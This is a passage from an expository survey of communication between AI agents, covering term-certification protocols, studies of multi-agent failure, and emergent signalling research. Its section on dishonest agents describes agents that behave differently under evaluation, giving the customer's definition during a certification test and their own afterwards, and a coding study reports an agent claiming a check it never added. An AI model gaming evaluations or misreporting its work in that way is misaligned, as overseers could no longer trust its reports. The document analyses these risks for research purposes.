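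Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, add that agents can interpret the same words differently even when they run on copies of the same model. Their developers may have fine-tuned them (trained them further on narrower material), given them different standing instructions or updated them separately. In the paper's example, one agent instructs another to "flag high-risk cases". If one applies "high-risk" to any concern and the other only to severe ones, the system either flags routine cases or misses real threats, and the messages don't reveal the mismatch.

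The same researchers ran a small test with language models. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to moderate content with six terms: harmful, misleading, sensitive, spam, benign and escalate. They trained each copy on 150 examples, with a different mix of labels for each so that the copies' judgements would diverge. The two copies contradicted each other in 5.3 percent of comparisons.

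Two models trained to differ still agreed about 19 times in 20, so they kept a great deal in common, but nothing in an ordinary exchange would have revealed the cases where they disagreed. The test can't show how often agents diverge in normal use, because the researchers produced the divergence themselves. It seems safe to conclude that language models can do much of the translation between vocabularies, but that the exact boundary of a term like "urgent" still depends on whoever writes each agent's instructions.

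### Certifying one term at a time

Schoenegger and colleagues propose a test of whether two agents apply a term in the same way. The test doesn't require looking inside either agent, so it avoids the old objection about beliefs. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they treat a term's meaning for an agent as the pattern of cases in which the agent assents to or dissents from it.

Both agents receive the same events, such as past orders, each with a public identifier. For every event, each agent gives a verdict of assent, dissent or neutral on the term. A public ledger records the agent, event, term and verdict. Nobody can alter earlier entries without leaving a trace, so a third party can repeat the calculation.

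The protocol then needs three counts for each term. The number of events on which at least one agent took a side is $n_{\text{aud}}$, the number on which both did is $k$, and the number on which they took opposite sides is $c$. The observed rate of contradiction is $c/k$. Because a sample can look better than the truth by luck, the protocol uses a cautious upper estimate, the Wilson bound:

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c(k-c)/k + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

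$z$ depends on $\delta$, the risk of error that the operators accept. For a risk of 5 percent, $z$ is 1.645. A term enters the "certified core" if $u$ is no higher than a chosen threshold $\tau$ and the coverage, $k/n_{\text{aud}}$, reaches a chosen minimum.

Suppose the two firms test "urgent", with $\tau$ and $\delta$ both at 5 percent, by running their agents through 130 past orders. Both agents are neutral on 10, only one takes a side on 20, and both take a side on 100. That makes $n_{\text{aud}} = 120$ and $k = 100$, so coverage is 83 percent. In 12 of the 100 orders, the hinges were about to run out but production hadn't stopped. The agents contradict each other on all 12, so $u$ comes to 18.4 percent and the term fails.

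Now suppose that the sample happened to contain only one such order:

$$u = \frac{1 + 1.353 + 1.645\sqrt{0.99 + 0.676}}{102.706} \approx 0.044$$

The term passes, although the agents and their rules have not changed. With two such orders, $u$ would be 5.9 percent and the term would fail. The choice of events therefore matters as much as the formula, and Schoenegger and colleagues accept that the method is suitable only where the sample covers the relevant contexts.

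If there are no contradictions, the formula reduces to $z^2/(k+z^2)$. A term then needs at least 52 comparisons to pass at 5 percent and 133 at 2 percent, the strict end of the range the paper suggests for safety-critical work.

The paper's theorem is that a certified term has a true contradiction rate of at most $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is slightly too strong, because the Wilson bound is an approximation. A term with a true rate just above 5 percent would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 6.9 percent of the time ($0.95^{52}$). The calculation also limits how often a bad term passes, not the share of certified terms that are bad, so bad terms may make up a large part of the core if most candidates are bad.

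### Deciding with certified terms only

Once the agents have a core, they must use only certified terms in any decision that requires agreement, a rule the paper calls core-guarded reasoning. They can still use other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages. If "urgent" had failed certification, the planning agent would have had to order with certified terms, perhaps an arrival date, which would have prevented Wednesday's mistake. The bound covers each term separately, so at a 5 percent threshold, a decision that depends on three terms could go wrong in up to 15 percent of cases.

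Schoenegger and colleagues first tried this on pairs of simulated agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for certification and then 600 to measure disagreement. Random noise turned 5 percent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 percent of the rest.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average terms certified, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
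| One agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random rules | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

If each agent reverses 1 percent of its verdicts, two identical agents will still disagree about 2 percent of the time, so the simulated agents did about as well on certified terms as the noise allowed. But even agents with identical rules lost more than a third of their terms, because a few random reversals are enough to make a term fail certification. When the rules were random, no terms were certified in 95 of 100 runs, which is the right outcome but leaves the agents no terms for joint decisions.

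A certificate can also go out of date when someone updates a model or the context changes. To correct for this, operators recertify the terms by repeating the test at intervals on recent events and removing any term that no longer passes. In a simulation of 50 rounds, the researchers changed one agent's use of a term at round 10. Without recertification, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. That average was still below the 5 percent threshold, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. Recertification, which tests each term separately, removed the altered term and brought disagreement back to about 2 percent, while the core shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

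Renegotiation can recover lost terms. The agent that has taken a side on more events is considered more "entrenched", and its usage becomes the reference. If the other agent adopts that usage, the two take the test again on new events. In the simulation, this brought the core back up to 4.0 terms. The rule looks doubtful between firms, because an agent that has judged more orders isn't necessarily right about them, and a large supplier's agent would set the reference nearly every time. Schoenegger and colleagues describe renegotiation as a sketch.

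With the two content-moderation models, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, at a threshold of 6 percent. Disagreement fell from 5.3 percent on all six terms to 2.6 percent on those two, which the paper reports as a reduction of 51 percent. But two terms measured on 50 events give at most 100 comparisons, so in a single run 2.6 percent means fewer than three contradictions, too few to estimate the size of the improvement reliably. A moderation system also can't do much without the four excluded terms, which were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate".

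### Phrases, larger groups and dishonest agents

The protocol certifies single terms, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk", as Schoenegger and colleagues note. None of their experiments tests a phrase or a whole instruction. Agents can also differ in how they apply a certified term, because an event on which one agent takes a side and the other is neutral lowers the coverage but doesn't count as a contradiction. The simulations required coverage of only 10 percent, so a term could pass even if one agent stayed neutral on nine out of ten of the events that the other judged.

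The experiments also involve only two agents at a time. A larger group would need a test for every pair, and skipping some pairs weakens the guarantee. If A and B contradict each other on 5 percent of events, and B and C on another 5 percent, A and C may do so on 10 percent.

Finally, the method assumes that agents give the same verdicts in the test as they would at work. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that cheating would take several steps of planning that are probably beyond current systems. That is weak reassurance, since they also list agents that behave differently under evaluation as one cause of diverging meanings. Between firms, the agent doesn't have to plan anything, because a supplier that wants its customers to trust its "urgent delivery" can instruct its agent to apply the customers' definition during the test and its own afterwards.

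## How often do teams of agents fail, and how much of it is communication?

In published tests, teams of language-model agents often fail at more than half of their tasks. Misunderstandings like the one over the urgent order explain only part of this, because some tasks are too hard for the model even when it works alone. As a rough estimate, a third of the failures come from how the agents work together, often because an agent doesn't use the information it needed and received.

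### What went wrong in seven existing systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a team built today would fail, because the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which their makers have long since replaced, and because failure rates also depend on how hard the tasks are.

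The kinds of failure are more useful. Cemri and colleagues distinguish fourteen, in three groups. System design covers problems such as an agent that disobeys the task description or repeats a step. Verification covers missing or incorrect checks. The remaining group, "inter-agent misalignment", includes agents that ignore a colleague's input or don't ask for clarification. (The term has nothing to do with an AI whose goals conflict with people's.)

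Misalignment between agents makes up about 32 percent of the failures in the latest version of the paper. An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, put it at 36.94 percent, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quoted that figure in June 2026. The 32 percent is too high as a measure of poor communication because it includes 13.2 percentage points for agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning, a mistake an agent can make when working alone. Without those failures, the share is about 19 percent.

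Labels like these describe what happened in a run, but they can't show that the run would have succeeded if an agent had asked its question. They also come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these failures with those between agents that have separate principals and private information. Some of the fourteen, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise there in the same form. Other failures are new, such as choosing a partner because of how its skills are worded, or never discovering that a partner has the needed skill. The furniture maker and the hinge supplier therefore can't assume that 19 or 32 percent applies to them.

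### Is it the model, the instructions or the teamwork?

To find out whether teamwork caused a failure, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without a partner. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with mazes of 6 by 6 cells drawn in text symbols. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half the cells in each, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. Each of 32 models then worked in three conditions, with 100 runs in each:

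- one agent with the complete map
- one agent with both half-maps
- two copies of the model with one half-map each, which had to agree on every move

The pairs could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. A grading model extracted the agreed moves, and software tried many coordinate systems when checking them, so an unusual notation didn't count against a pair. The score was

$$\frac{a-b}{a},$$

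where $a$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal and $b$ is the distance still left at the last valid position. On a route of eight steps, a pair that stops two steps short scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it began scores below zero.

Half the models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, which shows that combining scattered information is difficult even without a partner. When two copies of the same model had to work together, almost all the models did worse than they had alone. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap, and their checks suggest that limits on turns or text length don't explain it. Larger models and models trained to reason at length usually did better in pairs, but Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

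In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using programming tasks. Each of the 652 tasks requires adding two features to the same open-source software. In the team condition, each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the code, and the agents can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew that every task was possible.

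Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Out of 100 tasks, a lone agent would fail about 50 and a pair about 75. If pairs rarely succeed where a lone agent fails, about 25 of the pair's 75 failures, or a third, come from dividing the work. This is close to Cemri and colleagues' 32 percent, but partly by chance, because the third comes from comparing success rates and the 32 percent from counting labels.

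| Possible cause | Comparison that tests for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak | One agent with everything it needs | Half the models nearly always solve the maze, and leading coding models complete about half the tasks |
| The model can't combine scattered information | One agent with two half-maps | About a third of the models do worse |
| The agents don't share or use information | Two copies of the same model in place of one | Virtually all models do worse on mazes, and leading coding models lose half their successes |

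None of these comparisons tests for badly written instructions. Cemri and colleagues come closest, because their system-design group includes failures to follow the task description, but some of those failures were by agents that disobeyed clear instructions. Khatua and colleagues tried to improve their prompts and gained very little, so poor wording probably isn't the main cause of failure in their tests.

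### One failed exchange

Davidson and colleagues print part of a conversation between two Grok 3 agents that shows how a pair can lose information both of them had. Two cells next to the start matter here:

| Cell | Agent 1's map | Agent 2's map | Agent 1's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | Open | Hidden | (1,2) is open |
| Row 2, column 1 | Hidden | Wall | (2,1) is open |

Agent 1 gives the row first and then the column, without explaining this. It is right about (1,2), but it has no information about (2,1) and falsely claims that this cell is open.

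Agent 2 assumes that the column comes first, so it reads (1,2) as column 1, row 2. Its own map shows a wall there, so agent 1's true statement looks like a mistake. Agent 2 reads (2,1) as column 2, row 1, which is hidden on its map, so agent 1's false statement seems to fill a gap and happens to fill it correctly. If agent 1 now proposes a move to (1,2), it means a step to the right, but agent 2 reads it as a step down into a wall.

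Neither agent had an early reason to suspect a problem, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) mean the same in both systems. As in the dispute over "urgent", the agents agreed on every case they happened to check first.

One sentence about the order of the coordinates would have prevented the confusion. OpenAI's o3 typically did better. In the example that Davidson and colleagues show, o3 opens by setting out a coordinate system, fixing the starting position, requesting the missing cells and proposing a next step. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini opens by explaining the map's symbols but gives no clear starting position. Researchers call such efforts to establish a shared understanding "grounding". Across a large sample of conversations, those with more grounding tended to score higher, even after Davidson and colleagues accounted for model family and route length.

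### It matters who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and ran each pairing at least 50 times. This is a form of cross-play, which tests agents with partners they weren't built to work with. A strong model usually raised a weak partner's score but couldn't bring the pair up to its own level, even though it could veto every bad move.

Which model spoke first made a large difference. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 tended to copy its looser style and plan only the next few steps.

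The researchers then let o3 send just the opening message before a weak model took its place. The weak pairs scored substantially higher, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't simply have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, and the longer the two weak models had already talked, the less it helped. If a firm can afford a strong model for only part of a conversation, it should probably use it at the start.

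Pairing models from different makers can in itself hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than with the other. Pairs of the same model also had about 40 percent lower odds of a conflict. But disagreement can be useful. Grok 3 mini did well with other models partly because it challenged wrong moves.

### Messages that arrive but don't help

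Poor communication seems to be more than a shortage of messages. When Khatua and colleagues removed the message channel from their pairs of coding agents, the success rate didn't change significantly, although agents with the channel spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts, where two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. When one agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Runs in which agents mentioned exact files and line numbers also had fewer conflicts. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but still failed because they never discussed the values their code should use.

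To find out why teamwork broke down, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if it didn't | 42% | Agent A planned to call a function that B was adding, then wrote its code as if B's wouldn't exist |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | An agent reported that a check was in place, but the merged code didn't contain it |
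| An agent didn't communicate what its partner needed | 26% | "Which approach would you prefer?" received no answer |

Only 13 of the 50 runs failed mainly because of poor communication. In 21, one agent passed on the information but the other didn't act on it, so a better message format would do little to help. These figures cover only breakdowns in teamwork. The researchers had no category for features the model was unable to build, even though a lone agent fails about half the tasks.

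The set-up also makes teamwork unusually hard. Each agent works in a separate copy of the code, so it can't check whether its partner has done what it promised. Neither agent can test the merged code and fix what fails, as human programmers normally would. Khatua and colleagues recommend such checks, along with messages that include the actual code. Some successful pairs made specific promises, such as to edit only certain lines, or had both agents confirm who would do what, but the researchers rarely saw this.

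In a smaller test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Pairs succeeded on only about 25 percent of the whole collection, so these 46 tasks must have been easier than average, and the decline is more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

The maze and coding tests force agents to share work that one agent could do alone. Teams should do better when a job can be split into separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tests this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so a team couldn't outperform a single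 agent just by doing more computation.

The two familiar arrangements are an orchestrator with workers and a group of peers who can all message each other. The third is the orchestrator design with some messages between workers. In the fourth, "independent" agents work without contact, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team, relative to single agent |
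|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, peers | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4%, peers | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, orchestrator plus peer messages | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, orchestrator plus peer messages | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third examines operations, and even the worst team beat a single agent. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short series of steps that depend on each other. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. In a typical team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did the necessary work. The messages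 used up part of a fixed budget, so a firm willing to pay for more computation might lose less than the table suggests.

On average, across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Most reliably, teams helped less when a single agent already did well, and the benefit tended to disappear when the single agent's success rate was above about 45 percent. The researchers also built a formula to choose the best arrangement. Its choice was correct for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing, but it explains only a little over a third of the variation in success rates. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also criticizes the formula for not separating the size of a task from the arrangement of the agents. It is safer to measure a single agent first and add others only if the work divides naturally.

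### How far does an error travel?

A team may repeat one agent's error or catch it, depending on who checks the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, errors were amplified 17.2 times among independent agents but only 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. The number of failed tasks rises far less:

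| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to single agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the average success rates. The researchers give a slightly higher range for the same ratio, about 1.1 to 1.3, still far below 17. Once they accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success. The independent arrangement was also bound to do badly, because nothing in it compares the agents' answers. Letting the agents vote might have caught some of the errors.

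An orchestrator does seem to reduce one kind of error, leaving out a needed fact. The rate was 8.3 percent under an orchestrator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent under an orchestrator. The rate rose to 12.4 percent when workers could also message each other, perhaps because the agents had more exchanges to keep consistent.

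Communication can also spread a mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time. With more links, an agent can meet the same error several times. Suppose that each partner holding the error has an independent chance $\beta$ of passing it on. With $m$ such partners, the chance that an agent adopts it is

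$$1-(1-\beta)^m.$$

If $\beta$ is 30 percent, the chance is 30 percent with one partner and about 66 percent with three independent partners. In practice, partners may not be independent, especially if they run on the same model and tend to accept the same mistakes.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes two forecasting teams that failed in different ways. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence, so the team needed more questioning. In a group of peers that criticised each other's forecasts, a minority had the right answer but gave it up under pressure to agree, and less discussion might have helped.

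Dividing a job among agents also removes a safeguard that people may expect from using several of them. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that agents working on different parts don't duplicate each other's work, so there is no second answer to compare with the first. If a job has ten parts, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time.

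### Do newer models work together better?

The best direct evidence comes from a later test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which used three models that had played no part in building the formula. On the web research tasks, the results were:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

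All three models gained from working in a team, and the two Gemini models gained a lot. Even independent agents, which had done badly with older models, slightly outperformed a single Gemini agent. But progress between generations was uneven. Peer teams scored 43 percent on these tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, but 50 percent with GPT-5 and 48 percent with GPT-5.2. With about 100 tasks per test, differences this small could be due to chance. The formula also wrongly predicted that the orchestrator with peer messages would be the best arrangement for all three models. Another arrangement did better each time.

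Researchers still use mazes to study collaboration. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026), the prompt tells agents that some cells are hidden, that they will need to communicate and that their two maps together contain enough information. This makes it harder to blame the instructions when a pair fails.

The four main studies report no success rates for the leading models of autumn 2026. Davidson and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the strongest models Khatua and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models may well do better in pairs, since stronger models generally did in the maze tests. They also do better alone, so if the 45 percent pattern still holds, a team is worth the extra messages on fewer tasks.

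## How do agents come to invent their own way of communicating?

The agents in the maze and coding tests could write to each other in English. Agents that start without a shared language can still develop one, provided they earn a reward for coordinating and their later choices depend on what worked before.

### The smallest possible language

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. In his signalling game, a sender knows which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and takes an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players win if the receiver takes it.

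Suppose that one of the warehouse robots can see whether an aisle is blocked or clear, and that both are equally likely. It can send signal A or signal B. The other robot should turn back if the aisle is blocked and drive on if it is clear. A pure strategy is a fixed rule without any randomness. The sender has four of them and the receiver has four, which makes 16 pairs with these success rates:

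| Sender's rule | A: turn back, B: drive on | A: drive on, B: turn back | Always turn back | Always drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked: A, clear: B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Blocked: B, clear: A | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two pairs always succeed, two always fail and twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two that always succeed signalling systems. Some of the pairs that succeed half the time are also stable. For example, if the sender always sends A and the receiver always drives on, neither can do better by changing only its own rule.

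Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues showed in *Learning to signal* (2009) that a simple kind of reward learning avoids these traps. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with the signals A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked with the two actions. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the action marked on it. Both players put their balls back, and only if they win does each add another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

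Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The aisle is blocked, the sender draws A, the receiver draws "turn back", and they win. The sender's urn for blocked aisles now has two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for signal A has two "turn back" balls and one "drive on". This raises the pair's overall success rate only from 50 to 51.4 percent.

The lucky win with a blocked aisle also affects what happens when the aisle is clear. The sender is still equally likely to send A or B, but A now succeeds only a third of the time, because the receiver is more likely to turn back when it gets that signal. B succeeds half the time, so the urn for clear aisles will tend to gain B balls faster, starting to make B the signal for a clear aisle.

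Argiento and colleagues proved that in this two-state game the players approach perfect coordination in the long run. Swapping the labels A and B throughout would leave the game unchanged, so neither code has an advantage at the start, and luck in the early draws decides which one the players reach. The choice matters later, because a robot from a team that settled on the opposite code would misread every signal.

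Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They found that the players' average success still tends to rise, but that learning can end with a flawed code. With three states and three signals, for instance, the players might use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals as synonyms for the third. If the states are equally likely, they would succeed only two-thirds of the time, even though they have enough signals for a perfect code.

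### Learning messages by reward alone: RIAL

A robot with a camera sees too many different images to have an urn for each. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) uses neural networks instead and compares two ways of training them.

The first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as one more kind of action:

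1. An agent's network receives its current observation, the latest message from its partner and a memory of earlier steps.
2. The network estimates how much future reward would follow from each action and each message.
3. The agent usually takes the action and sends the message with the highest estimates, but 5 percent of the time it picks at random to try something new.
4. When the reward arrives, training corrects the estimates for the action and message that the agent chose.

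The last step makes learning slow. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly. If the receiver does the wrong thing, training makes the sender less likely to send that message again, even though the message was useful.

### Sending the receiver's error back: DIAL

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender more than a score. During training, it connects the two networks directly:

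1. The sender's network outputs a number $m$, which goes into the receiver's network with some random noise.
2. The receiver acts, and the training program calculates its error, the gap between the reward it predicted and a better estimate based on what happened.
3. The program works out how this error would have changed if the incoming number had been slightly higher or lower.
4. It passes that information back to the sender's network and adjusts the network so that its future messages reduce the receiver's error.

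After training, the agents can send only a 0 or a 1. The message the receiver gets is therefore

$$\hat{m} = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(m + \text{noise}) & \text{during training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{during use} \end{cases}$$

The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. Without it, a sender could learn to encode information in small differences, such as that between 0.61 and 0.64, which would disappear when the program rounds the message. Noise makes such differences unreliable, so training pushes the messages towards 0 or 1.

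DIAL needs one training program with access to both networks. That is practical for a firm that trains all its robots in a simulator, but the furniture maker and the hinge supplier would have to give each other access to their models.

### Prisoners and handwritten digits

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light. The prisoners can communicate only by switching this light on or off when they are in the room. The prisoner in the room may also announce that everyone has been there. The team gets 1 point if this is true and loses 1 if it is false.

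Even with only four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible strategies, according to the paper's formula. With three prisoners and six days, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. In the protocol that DIAL learned, the light shows anyone who enters after the second day whether one or two prisoners have already been there.

With four prisoners, the best results came from DIAL when all the agents used copies of the same network. RIAL with a separate network for each agent did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Sharing a network helps because the agents don't each have to learn the same code.

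In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. Each could send one bit per turn and had four useful turns, which allows 16 messages, enough to identify any of the ten digits. They received a reward only at the end. Agents trained with DIAL developed a binary code for the digits, while those trained with RIAL failed to learn.

Foerster and colleagues use a simpler game to explain RIAL's difficulties. The sender and receiver each see their own random bit, and the receiver chooses between two actions. The correct action depends on both bits. The team gains a point if the receiver chooses correctly and loses a point otherwise. Until the receiver has learned to use the messages, every message leads to a gain as often as a loss. Each message therefore has an average value of zero, so RIAL has no basis for choosing among them. DIAL's corrections also depend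 on the receiver's own bit and action, so they don't cancel out in the same way.

These results are ten years old and the tasks were tiny, but they show that agents can develop a code without any examples of language, and that learning is much easier when the sender gets detailed feedback from the receiver.

### Talking about pictures

In a reference game, a sender has to tell a receiver which of several objects is the target. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents see the same two pictures, but only the sender knows which is the target. It sends one symbol from a set of 10 or 100. The receiver, which sees the pictures in random order, then chooses one. Both agents get a point if the receiver chooses the target.

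After 50,000 training games, the agents succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time. Their codes depended heavily on the design of the sender's network. Senders with a design that made it easier to compare the pictures feature by feature used between 38 and 58 of the 100 available symbols. Senders with the other design used only two, no matter how many were available.

The agents had learned to win the game with only two symbols, because winning didn't require a name for each of the 463 kinds of thing. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the symbols roughly separated living things from non-living ones. If the symbols conveyed only that distinction, the receiver would have to guess whenever both pictures came from the same group, and would succeed only about three-quarters of the time if the two groups were equally common. The sender sees both pictures, so its symbol probably indicates which of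 them has more of some visual quality.

The researchers then changed the game so that the agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. This prevented the agents from relying on details of one photograph. The first design still succeeded every time, while the second design's success rate fell to between 92 and 98 percent.

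Agents can also learn to use human words if training encourages it. In a further experiment, the sender alternated between playing the game and learning the English names of 100 kinds of object. The researchers then showed people the sender's words with pairs of pictures that mostly contained none of those objects. People chose the right picture 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten participants understood.

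### Why a good score doesn't prove communication

In a reference game, the receiver can't know the target without the sender's symbol, so a high score shows that the agents communicate. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, points out that a high score doesn't show this in richer settings, where communication only helps with another task. The warehouse robots might deliver more parcels without communicating, because they drive better or because each has learned to keep to the right.

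If the same robots get more reward when the designer trains them with a communication channel than without one, they must be using it somehow. Switching the channel off after training is less informative, because a neural network can fail simply because its input looks unfamiliar, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two parts of communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving a message changes its behaviour. A robot that sends the message "A" whenever it is about to turn left is signalling, but it and its partner aren't communicating if the partner drives the same way whatever message it receives.

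One might expect signalling to appear only if someone listens. Lowe and colleagues tested this with games in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives both their rewards. The agents could see the tables, which changed at random every round, and exchanged one symbol each before acting. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, where zero means nothing at all:

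| How the agents trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the partner's real messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With random messages in their place | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Without any training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The scores in the first two rows are about the same, although in the second condition the partner never received the messages. Both are above the 0.016 maximum for entirely random messages, but that doesn't show that the agents were communicating, because the signals were a by-product of the network's design. An agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so once those layers had learned to separate situations by the best action, the messages tended to differ too. This link mostly disappeared when the researchers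 used separate networks for actions and messages.

To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues hold one game fixed, replace the message with each possible alternative and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. The causal influence of communication in that game is, in essence,

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$, $p(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ when the researchers supply that message, and $p(a)$ is the average over messages. If the message makes no difference, every logarithm is zero. In the games with two actions, the measured influence was within 2 percent of its minimum 89.3 percent of the time. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9 percent.

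Holding the game fixed is important because a robot might respond to "I'm turning left" by going right in one aisle and waiting in another. A researcher who only counted which actions followed which messages across all aisles might see no relationship between them, even though the robot responded every time.

The agents had good reason to ignore each other's messages. When the researchers trained another network to predict an agent's action, it did almost as well without the message, because the reward tables already contained most of the information it needed.

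Researchers disagree about how much listening should require. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, instead counts a receiver as listening even if it actively processes a message and then disregards it. The behavioural definition seems more useful to anyone supervising agents because it comes with a test. But it is only a minimum, since an agent that responds to a message in a harmful or senseless way also passes.

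The distinction applies equally to agents that write English. When one of the coding agents ignored its partner's plan, a log of their messages would have shown plenty of signalling, but only the code would have shown that the agent hadn't acted on the plan.

### Conventions among language models

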